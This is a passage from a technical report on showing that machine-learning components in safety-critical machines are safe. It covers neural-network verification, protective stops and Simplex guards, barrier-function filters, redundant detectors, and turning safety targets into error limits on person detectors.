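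Bak and Tran proved safety only for the version with rounded inputs, and only if the protected aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That is at least 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises. At 964 feet per second, they found that the original networks allowed another collision.

Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. The researchers ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters and found an average of 17 collisions per batch when both aircraft stayed at the same height. When the height difference was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained no collisions.

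The results concern an early prototype. Closed-loop proofs can succeed for simpler designs. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two simplified systems inspired by the ACAS X family. One of them, HorizontalCAS, has fewer networks than ACAS Xu and half as many neurons in each layer.

### How far current tools scale

Verification tools have improved greatly since Reluplex. In an annual competition in 2026, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each ACAS Xu problem had a time limit of just under two minutes. Some of these problems originally took days to solve.

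An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million, about 10,000 times as many. The size of the input region matters too. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. In another set of problems, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the factory robot covers in about seven millionths of a second.

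Larger changes quickly make it harder to prove that answers stay correct, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One such network classifies 84 per cent of a standard set of tiny photographs correctly. If every pixel may change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, α,β-CROWN can prove that the answer stays correct for only 66 per cent of the photographs. A similar network trained to tolerate changes of 8 steps classifies 57 per cent correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that the answer withstands changes of that size for 35 per cent.

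The competition also includes control problems in which a tool has to prove a safety condition for every state of a simulated machine. The networks in these problems have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and two to six numbers describe the machine's state. Such a proof is much closer to what a builder would need for a brake or valve controller, although it also depends on how well the simulation matches the real machine.

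An assessor would also have to trust the tool. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems and had no such results. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that input, but a claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can verify.

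### Why "every image with a pedestrian" is different

The ACAS Xu proofs are possible because the input region could be written as numerical limits. "Close ahead and approaching" was defined as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and similar limits on heading and speed. Engineers can dispute these limits, but a solver can check whether any five input values fall inside them.

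A single colour image from SMIRK's camera consists of more than a million numbers, and no known set of inequalities separates the images that contain a pedestrian from those that don't.

Researchers get around this by starting from an image that someone has labelled and allowing small changes to its pixels. One such problem in the competition uses a much-reduced version of the YOLO detector and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The tool has to prove that the detector still finds the object after any permitted change. Such a proof is useful against sensor noise, but it doesn't cover a person in the image taking one more step, because a moving leg changes many pixels by far more than the proof allows.

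Another approach uses a second network to generate the images. In one competition problem, a generator draws the view of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. The tool can then check every image the generator produces within a small range of those numbers. This again defines the input region precisely, but someone has to show that the generator can draw everything the camera will capture, including a mechanic kneeling in front of a dark pallet. That is as hard as establishing the original claim about the detector.

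Builders have a strong reason to keep recognition and control in separate components. If the controller receives a distance and a speed, a solver can prove that it never commands a forbidden speed, regardless of how it was trained. The proof assumes that the distance is correct, and only tests can show how often the detector gets it right. With a single network from camera to brakes, the builder can't get even this limited proof.

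## Can a conventional safety system guard a learned one?

Builders who cannot show that a learned component is safe enough usually let it run the machine but add a simpler function that can override it. The chemical plant in Yokkaichi works this way, with interlocks and an emergency shutdown around its learned controller. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469 favors this kind of failure-tolerant architecture over improving the AI alone. The advantage is that engineers can verify the simpler function by conventional methods, whatever the network does. But the function still has to measure the danger correctly, and the machine needs a safe state it can reach in time.

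### The protective stop

The most common guard is an independent protective stop. On the factory robot, a certified laser scanner applies the brakes through its own safety controller. The learned planner can output any route and speed, but it can't release the brakes.

The scanner has to trigger while the robot still has room to stop. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking *a*, the stopping distance is

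s = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance is 0.30 + 1.125, or about 1.43 metres. This is 15 centimetres less than in the first section, where sensing and deciding took 0.3 seconds.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.13 m | 0.23 m |
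| 1.0 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 0.70 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.30 m | 1.13 m | 1.43 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.40 m | 2.00 m | 2.40 m |

These distances are enough for someone standing still. The robot needs 1.7 seconds to stop from 1.5 metres per second, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.7 metres in that time. Protecting that person as well requires a field of more than four metres, which will seldom be empty in a busy aisle.

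### What the guard costs

The robot loses 1.5 seconds when it brakes from 1.5 metres per second and speeds up again at the same rate. If it also waits five seconds for the path to clear, it loses 6.5 seconds per stop. Forty such stops an hour would take up about 7 per cent of its working time.

Slowing down also delays a robot. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a proposal from Amazon Robotics, would limit a warehouse robot to 1 metre per second within two metres of a person and to 0.5 metres per second within one metre. With the braking figures above, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second would have to react when the person is still 2.9 metres away. If people work all along a 30-metre aisle, the robot needs at least 30 seconds to travel it instead of 20.

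Some of this time is lost when vehicles slow down for harmless pallets, so designers want AI inside the safety function, even though it must then meet PL d. NVIDIA, which sells technology for such systems, promises "fewer slowdowns" from AI agents that use cameras around the building.

### Switching to a proven controller

The Simplex architecture extends the idea of the protective stop to machines that need a more elaborate safeguard than brakes. It has a high-performance controller that isn't fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety, and doesn't have to do the same job as the high-performance one.

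The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. For the factory robot, that means switching before the free distance ahead falls below the stopping distance. For machines with more complicated motion, engineers have to calculate the set of recoverable states. They can rarely find the whole set, so they use a smaller set of states that they can prove are recoverable. As a result, the monitor takes control away from the AI earlier than necessary.

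*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small rover that drove through a corridor, steered by a neural network and guarded by a separate monitor. The network was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The monitor used only laser distance measurements and divided the space around the rover into three zones. It capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle one. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person confirmed that it could continue. The network and the monitor ran on the same chip, but a hypervisor kept their programs apart.

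When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within a tenth of a second. They then doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The rover began to weave, but the speed caps limited its speed, and it finished the course without colliding or stopping.

The side zones are less convincing. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so Nesti and colleagues made these zones smaller to avoid many needless stops. They argued that smaller zones were enough because the network never commands more than 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. A guard shouldn't rely on the system it guards working correctly, and the designers accepted that dependence to reduce the number of stops.

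### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex takes control away from the AI all at once. A safety filter instead corrects each command only as far as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define as follows. Engineers choose a function *h* of the machine's state *x* that is zero or positive whenever the machine is safe. A command *u* is acceptable if

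ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The safety margin *h* may shrink, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. If the AI asks for the command k(x), the filter solves

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

and sends the machine the acceptable command closest to the one the AI wanted.

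Suppose the factory robot must stay at least half a metre from a fixed obstacle at distance *d*. Then h = d − 0.5, and as the robot approaches the obstacle, *h* shrinks at the robot's speed *v*. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. If the planner commands 1.5 metres per second, the filter leaves the command unchanged at three metres, reduces it to 0.7 metres per second at 1.2 metres, and reduces it to zero at half a metre.

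The rule keeps the robot from coming too close only if the robot can brake hard enough. From 1.5 metres per second, it would have to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, and it can manage only 1. The engineer has to choose a gentler α, two thirds of *h*, so the robot starts to slow down at 2.75 metres instead of 2, not counting reaction time. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) deals with such limits for filters with a single safety condition. Its method tests whether at least one command within the actuators' range is acceptable, and finishes in a known number of steps. When a general-purpose solver finds no safe command, it doesn't necessarily show whether none exists or the solver merely failed to find one, and a guard has to distinguish the two cases in time to do something else.

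Neither design is clearly better. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that filters need continuous optimisation and can make commands switch rapidly back and forth, while Simplex restricts the AI to the proven recoverable set. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, if the limits are too simple, the AI ends up imitating the limiter and gives the builder no benefit.

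### Machines that cannot simply stop

An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it needs a different safe action. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier function, used on a modified F-16 fighter, whose safe action is a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight. The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began this manoeuvre now. It calculates the smallest margin to any limit during the manoeuvre and checks that the aircraft ends in a condition it can maintain. As the margin shrinks, the software blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight until it has full control.

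In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, g-force and permitted airspace, even when the pilot tried to break them. The system supervised a human in these flights, but it could supervise a neural network in the same way because its calculation doesn't depend on where a command comes from.

On a motorway, a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. Reaching the hard shoulder is safer, but the car then has to find a gap in the next lane and recognise whether the shoulder is free. A backup controller that does this needs much of the perception that made the main controller hard to verify. In a chemical reactor, some reactions keep producing heat after the feed valve has closed, so cooling must keep running in the safe state.

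Stopping a machine can be dangerous in factories too. A two-legged robot that loses power, for example, can fall on someone nearby. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) warns that stopping a robot midway through an action can create new risks, and recommends withdrawing its permission to act at random moments during testing to see what it does.

### What the guard can measure

Ordinary instruments measure an F-16's altitude and acceleration, and a laser measures the distance to a wall. Guards that use these measurements work because they don't have to recognise anything. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) points out that classical barrier-function filters assume full perception of the surroundings. If a learned detector supplies *d* in the inequality and misses a kneeling mechanic, the filter uses the distance to the wall behind the mechanic, and its mathematical guarantee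 applies only to the wall.

The guard removes the learned controller from the safety argument, but learned perception stays in it.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

One response is to monitor the learned detector for unfamiliar inputs. An out-of-distribution detector scores each image by how much it differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

The monitor can calculate the score in several ways. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers, and the monitor can measure how far this list lies from the lists for the training images. Another method trains a second network to compress images and redraw them. It redraws familiar scenes well and strange ones badly, so the difference between the original and the copy can serve as the score. A third method runs several networks on the same image and measures how much their outputs differ. Using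 the detector's own confidence takes the least computation, but the Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence.

Developers set the monitor's alarm threshold using familiar images. If they allow one false alarm per 1,000 images, a monitor that checks ten camera images a second raises about 36 false alarms an hour. If one image in 100,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those, it raises a genuine alarm about once every three hours, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. Staff will soon ask for a higher threshold, which lets more unfamiliar images through. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce the number of alarms but also delay the reaction.

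A detector can be right about an unfamiliar image. SMIRK's anomaly filter, for example, rejected a construction worker whom the detector had found. It is worse when the detector misses a person in an image that a filter scores as familiar, which may happen with a mechanic in dark overalls on a dark floor.

The response to an alarm matters as much as the score. SMIRK's filter cancels braking, which is the opposite of what a factory robot should do. Negri proposes graded responses, in which the robot slows to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds of an unfamiliar input. That is sensible in a hall where conditions are getting worse, but it can't protect someone already in front of the robot, because a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second could cover 2.5 metres in those two seconds, well over its stopping distance.

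Negri's acceptance test requires the robot to slow down every time testers inject a fault. Passing it would show that the robot responds to the faults the testers thought of. In March 2026 the design was still a proposal, and a 30-day trial on ten robots had not yet been scheduled.

### An envelope for a robot arm

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, combined several such measures for the Japanese company Hitachi. Its *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulation in which a robot arm carried a cube to a target while a worker entered its workspace in different ways. The arm's planner had been trained by reinforcement learning, which did not guarantee that its movements would be safe.

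The engineers started from a general list of AI risk factors, identified those that affected the arm, and chose a countermeasure for each. These self-protecting, self-monitoring or self-checking measures together form an "AI Safety Envelope" around the planner. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure alone increased the share that ended safely, and all of them together increased it further. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely without it, and Fraunhofer IKS considers the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

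*Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the measures are effective and a step towards using such planners in safety-critical systems. The improvement is evidence that the measures catch different problems, but it doesn't show that the few remaining failures are rare enough to meet a performance level. Fraunhofer's project page gives neither the safety rate nor the loss in completed tasks. A real worker may also behave in ways that the simulation didn't include.

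### Two detectors instead of one

Hardware engineers deal with an unreliable part by fitting a second one. Suppose the robot has two person detectors, each of which misses one person in 1,000, and brakes if either of them finds someone. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as darkness:

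0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

The pair now misses one person in 10,000, a hundred times as many as before. The shared cause accounts for more than 99 per cent of these misses, so a third detector with the same weakness would hardly help.

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's 1986 finding that separately written versions of a program don't fail independently. Theorists in the 1980s attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone. Suppose two scenes in 1,000 are very hard, and every detector misses half of the people in those scenes and nobody elsewhere. Each detector misses one person in 1,000, but two of them together still miss one in 2,000, even if the teams that built them worked independently.

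*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured how often neural detectors fail together on images from a driving simulator. It counted both missed objects and false detections as errors.

| Detectors | Objects that all of them get wrong |
|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% |
| YOLOv8n with five camera positions | 9.7% |
| YOLOv8n and its relative YOLOv11n | 14.5% |
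| FCOS and SSD, two different designs | 7.1% |
| Five different designs | 4.4% |

FCOS and SSD were the best of the 21 pairs tested. Their average error rate works out at about 20 per cent, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on less than 4 per cent of objects. In fact, both were wrong on 7.1 per cent. The two YOLO models shared about four times as many errors as independent detectors would. These are small models with high error rates, and a rectangle in slightly the wrong place counted as an error, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a good detector would miss a person. But they do contradict the hope in ISO/IEC TR 5469 that separately trained models are "unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test cases".

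Different designs clearly helped more than extra cameras. The technical report also recommends different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. Different sensors are probably the most valuable of these, since lasers, unlike cameras, work in the dark. Neither can detect a person behind a rack, however. A robot that brakes whenever any detector reports a person also brakes for every detector's false alarms, so redundancy brings back the productivity problem.

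### Should AI ever carry the safety layer?

Michael Bearman, chief legal and safety officer of the robot maker Vecna Robotics, argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* that AI may choose a robot's route but must never decide whether the robot stops for a worker. He reasons that an AI-based safety system has no true fail-safe because nobody fully understands how it will behave in every situation. He wants a separate safety layer that follows defined, verifiable logic and keeps working when the navigation system misreads its surroundings.

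Part of the argument relies on a comparison with chatbots that invent facts, which doesn't fit a person detector with frozen parameters well. The main point holds without that comparison, because nobody can list the people such a detector will miss.

But a conventional safety system, however predictable, protects people only from the dangers its designers gave it a way to detect. One of Bearman's own examples shows this. In 2018, a robot in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment, and 24 went to hospital. The robot had worked as designed, but its safety system did not account for what it was carrying. Bearman uses the case to argue for a risk assessment at every site, which would have been the right remedy.

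Sometimes no conventional sensor can detect the danger. The German driverless-train project safe.trAIn (2025) assumes that, with current technology, only machine learning can detect obstacles on an open line. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 550 metres to stop, while the laser on Negri's warehouse robot has a range of 25 metres. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an article from the GRASP Lab, makes a similar point about context. A limit on speed or force can't distinguish safely pouring hot water into a mug from pouring it onto a hand.

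Bearman's rule is right for the factory robot's basic stop, where a certified scanner is sufficient and the drawback is lost time, but it goes too far as a rule for every machine. On an open railway line, it would mean keeping a human driver. That may well be safer today, but it depends on how often the driver and the detector each miss an obstacle.

The Polish firm Nomagic runs a learned model in warehouse robots inside a "harness" of its older, conventional software, which catches errors and enforces safety. Its chief executive and the head of its AI lab told Fortune (2026) that they expect stronger models to make parts of the harness unnecessary. A good safety record with the harness in place wouldn't justify removing any of it, since the harness may be the reason for the record. Nomagic would need to know how often the older software intervened, and what would have happened if it hadn't.

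## How does a system safety target become a requirement on the model?

Safety standards set targets for a complete function. For the factory robot's protective stop, PL d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Developers of a learned detector usually measure the share of test images it gets right. In the National Academies' *making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, the engineer George Pappas contrasts the 95 or 97 per cent accuracy that may satisfy machine learning researchers with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that safety-critical systems need. The gap is probably large, but the two figures can't be compared directly because, as with the railway figures, accuracy per image is not a failure rate.

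### The failure probability of a model

Pai defines a model's failure probability as

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) × P(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. P(x) is the share of inputs in use that are x, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose the robot's detector meets only four kinds of scene:

| Scene | Share of inputs | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
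| Person walking | 0.900 | Right | 0 |
| Person carrying a ladder | 0.080 | Right | 0 |
| Person crouching | 0.019 | Right | 0 |
| Person kneeling in dark overalls | 0.001 | Wrong | 0.001 |

The failure probability is 0.001. In machine learning theory, the generalisation error is the expected loss on inputs from the conditions of use. Like the failure probability, it is a sum over all inputs, but with the loss on x in place of 1(x). If every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and every right answer a loss of 0, the two sums are identical. With this loss, the generalisation error can be used directly in a fault tree, the diagram safety engineers use to combine the failure probabilities of a system's parts.

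The computer that runs the model can fail too, as *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) points out, so the model's errors can't account for the whole target. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) propose allocating to the model's errors part of the failure rate that a safety integrity level allows for random hardware failures. If the robot's detector is allocated half of the failure rate allowed under PL d and the robot meets ten people an hour, the detector can miss at most one person in 20 million.

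### From a taxi operation to a single image

Pai derives such a requirement in full for an aircraft emergency braking system. The system uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxies, and warns the crew when they approach a restricted area. The crew are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a "minor" failure, which aviation guidance allows once in 1,000 flight hours. The fault tree allows a missed sign in 4 of every 10,000 flights. Pai assumes that an aircraft meets two signs per flight and therefore halves this to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

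The detector has to find the sign from up to 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, which is enough for twelve images at ten a second. The software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of the twelve, so it fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image, and the images fail independently,

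P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images are the misses. With p = 0.1, exactly seven misses have a probability of 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. Eight or more misses add 0.000003. The total of 0.00005 is a quarter of the budget. At p = 0.124, the total reaches 0.0002 and uses up the budget.

Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image in testing and limits the generalisation error to 0.124. The gap between the two values allows for measurement error, and Pai calculates from this gap that a test needs at least 26,393 independent images.

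Another of Pai's requirements fits less well. It limits the share of misses in a twelve-image sequence to 0.187, so it allows at most two misses. A detector that exactly met the 0.1 limit would break this rule in about one in nine sequences, even though the software would still confirm the sign with nine detections.

The derivation also leaves out false alarms, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. If five detections were enough to confirm a sign, the limit on misses would rise to about 0.17, but the crew would get more false warnings.

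### Twelve images of the same sign

All twelve images show the same sign from nearly the same angle within 1.2 seconds. If dirt or glare hides the sign from the detector in one image, it will probably do so in the next. In the extreme case, the detector misses a sign either in all twelve images or in none. A miss rate of 0.1 per image then gives a failure probability of 0.1, which is 500 times the budget.

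Most detectors will fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Suppose the detector misses certain signs in every image, while its misses of all other signs are independent. The overall miss rate stays at 0.1 throughout this table:

| Share of misses due to signs missed in every image | Failure probability | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| 1% | 0.001 | 5 times |
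| 10% | 0.01 | 50 times |
| All | 0.1 | 500 times |

In the second row, only one sign in 1,000 is permanently invisible to the detector, but that is already too many for the budget. At this miss rate, the budget allows the detector to miss at most about 1.5 signs in 10,000 entirely. The miss rate per image is almost no help in determining whether the detector meets that limit.

The factory robot shows how heavily the formula relies on misses being independent. The robot's limit of one missed person in 20 million is 4,000 times stricter than the aircraft's. Yet if the system requires at least six detections in twelve images, the formula still lets the detector miss a person in 3.6 per cent of images. An assessor should distrust such a lenient requirement, because in SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, sequences with repeated misses were about seventy times as common as they would be if misses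 were independent.

Pai concedes that the images are correlated and do not meet the independence condition, but argues that the formula serves only to write the requirements. Developers must then test the component on realistic, correlated sequences against all the requirements, including the limit of 2 in 10,000 for the whole component. Pai also argues that random failure lies between a detector that is always right and one that is always wrong, so requirements based on it represent the tolerable worst case.

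The table shows that independence is the favourable case, so that last argument doesn't hold. The rest of the defence works, but only because of the limit on the whole component. A team that meets that limit on realistic sequences has shown what matters, whatever its miss rate per image, but testing only for a miss rate of 0.1 doesn't show that the component meets the limit. A miss rate of 0.1 is a reasonable goal during development but would be dangerous as the sole acceptance criterion.

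### Which errors count

Pai's requirement amounts to a recall of at least 0.9. Recall is the share of the objects present that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, so a detector that never reports anyone is 99 per cent accurate in a hall where 99 of every 100 images show no people. Mean average precision summarises precision over many thresholds and averages it over object types, so it includes thresholds that the machine will never use.

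These metrics ignore the consequences of an error. If a detector finds two of four vehicles, its recall is 0.5 whichever two it finds. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) points this out and measures recall separately for each level of collision risk. In the invented example below, the robot sees 50 people at the far end of the hall and two in its path each hour, and it has to stop only for the two in its path.

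| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Distant people missed | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| People in the path missed | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Recall | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| Dangerous failures per hour | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Detector B has the better recall and a thousand times as many dangerous failures.

In published comparisons, safety scores have been both higher and lower than the usual detection metrics. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports a recall of 0.60 but a safety score of 0.78 for the detector YOLOv3 on a rural road with only two objects. The safety score was higher because one object was too far away to matter. In *EPSM* (2025), the usual object detection metrics averaged over 0.95, while the paper's own safety score for objects averaged about 0.7 and fell as low as 0.02.

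The length of each gap in detection also matters. A detector that misses every tenth image and one that misses everything for one second in ten have the same recall, but the second lets the robot travel 1.5 metres without detecting anything. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate above about 75 per cent of images prevented no further collisions, while the length of the gaps had a much greater effect. Testers therefore have to decide in advance whether a single missed image counts as an error. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) also describes how to record each detection at the time it reaches the planning software, so that detections delayed by slow computation count as misses.

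One remedy is to weight each object. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes weights based on distance, whether the paths will cross and the time until they do. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) uses such weights to define

safety-weighted recall = weight of the objects detected / weight of all objects present

If three people have weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.05, a detector that misses only the last scores 0.96 and one that misses only the first scores 0.26, while ordinary recall is 0.67 for both. The score helps developers choose between detectors, but it depends on distance and time limits that they pick, and it isn't a probability, so they can't use it in a fault tree.

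A limit on one kind of error can also hide another. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) limited the share of wrong detections among those that a laser-based car detector passed on. The detector could meet this limit by discarding uncertain detections. When a threshold chosen in one condition still met a 1 per cent limit in another, it discarded at least 71 per cent of the correct detections. Because a detector that reported nothing would also meet the limit, Patel and Jung report with each result the share of correct detections that were kept.

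Patel and Jung also applied a threshold set in clear weather to recordings made in rain. The average share of wrong detections rose from 9 to 17 per cent, but a standard measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections improved slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. The rainy recordings came from different places and traffic, so rain may not be the cause. When they treated whole recordings, rather than single frames, as independent, they had too little data to show whether the detector met any of their target limits.

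### Dividing the risk between hazards

To get a requirement that is still a probability, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, start from a budget for crashes caused by wrong perception. They divide it among the scenarios from the hazard analysis, such as turning left in front of an oncoming car. The risk in each scenario is

P(scenario) × P(dangerous series of errors in that scenario) × P(crash after such a series)

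The detector mainly affects the middle factor. Salay and colleagues split this factor again by conditions such as rain or lighting, each weighted by how often it occurs in the scenario. They then convert the result into limits on errors in single images, with a separate formula for each condition. They argue that position errors in rain can be independent from one image to the next. But a reflective car body keeps causing the same error, so the formula for that condition must not assume independence.

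*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the method to an automated car approaching a stopped car. The tracker loses the stopped car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive images, and five more misses lead to a crash. Only misses in the region that matters for the automated car's path count. If the miss rate is 0.1 and misses are independent, the probability of missing the car in fourteen given consecutive images is 10⁻¹⁴. Misses are not independent if the detector can't recognise a particular car at all, and the automated car will then hit it every time. The developers therefore mainly need to know how common such cars are.

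The method depends on a complete list of scenarios. Salay and colleagues suggest an American list that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, with the remaining 0.6 per cent as a basis for the unknown scenarios. They state their assumption that data on crashes caused by people also apply to automated cars. This assumption is weak for learned detectors, which can miss things that no driver would.

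Pai mentions research that uses human vision as the standard instead. The detector must still work after any change to an image that doesn't impair people's ability to recognise what it shows. Developers can test this requirement, but it isn't derived from a hazard, so it doesn't limit how many dangerous failures remain.

### Can software have a failure probability?

Some engineers consider this exercise a category mistake. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that software doesn't corrode or tire, and that its reliability is either 1 or 0. A contributor to a safety mailing list wrote that "the software does not fail, the system does" (*Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*).

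Daniels and Tudor mainly dispute the assumption that a program has the same chance of success on every run. They describe a program with a counter that overflows, so it works 65,535 times in a row and fails the next time. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020, so its record would mislead an engineer who trusted it. The aviation guideline DO-178C also warns against deriving failure rates from software levels.

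A program that always fails on the same inputs still has a failure probability, once someone specifies how often those inputs occur. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, compare a program to a die. Anyone who knew the exact speed, spin and air currents could calculate how the die would land, but each outcome still has a probability because those conditions vary from throw to throw.

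IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as a probability (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*), but it doesn't require developers to demonstrate that probability for the software. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) adds that systematic faults contribute to a system's failure rate even if the target covers only random faults. According to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, engineers have successfully used such statistics to assess protection software in British nuclear power plants.

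The reply is right in principle, but the objections show when the numbers can be trusted. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock with no memory. A frozen detector that processes each image separately also has no memory, so the counterexample doesn't apply to it, though it does apply to a tracker, which keeps information from earlier images.

Ladkin and Littlewood propose a way to avoid this problem for software that returns to a known starting state. They treat everything the software receives between two resets as a single input. One encounter between the robot and a person would then be one input, and its failure probability would not depend on assuming that the images are independent. The encounters would still have to be independent, which they are not if the same mechanic kneels at the same machine every morning.

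The example of 29 February is harder to answer, because it concerns conditions that the record doesn't contain. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the record, not just a similar one. They give the example of an infrequent, though not rare, input that switches a program into maintenance mode, where it stops doing its job. New work clothes might be enough to make a person detector fail. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that failure rates also differ between users of identical software. A supplier therefore can't put a failure probability on a detector's data sheet without saying where the buyer will use it.

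Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on better requirements and formal proof than on failure probabilities. They note that in nearly thirty years, no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed under DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly. That is a strong record for conventional software, but a learned person detector has no detailed written requirements to check it against, so failure probabilities are the builder's only way to show that it misses people rarely enough.

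## How can training data be shown to be adequate?

Training data takes the place of a written specification, so developers need to show that the images cover the situations in the hazard analysis and that a detector can't do well on those images by relying on irrelevant features.

### From a safety requirement to a set of images

The most detailed guidance comes from the car industry. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) defines a separate life cycle for data sets. The examples below apply it to the factory robot.

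| Step | What developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | State what the data must contain | People kneeling at every distance up to three metres |
| Design | Choose what to record, simulate or alter | Film in two halls and note the posture and lighting |
| Implementation | Collect and label the images | Draw a box around each person |
| Verification | Check the data against the requirements | Count the kneeling people at each distance |
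| Validation | Check that the data suits its purpose | Find out if a detector trained on it works in the hall |
| Maintenance | Update the data when conditions change | Add images when staff get new overalls |
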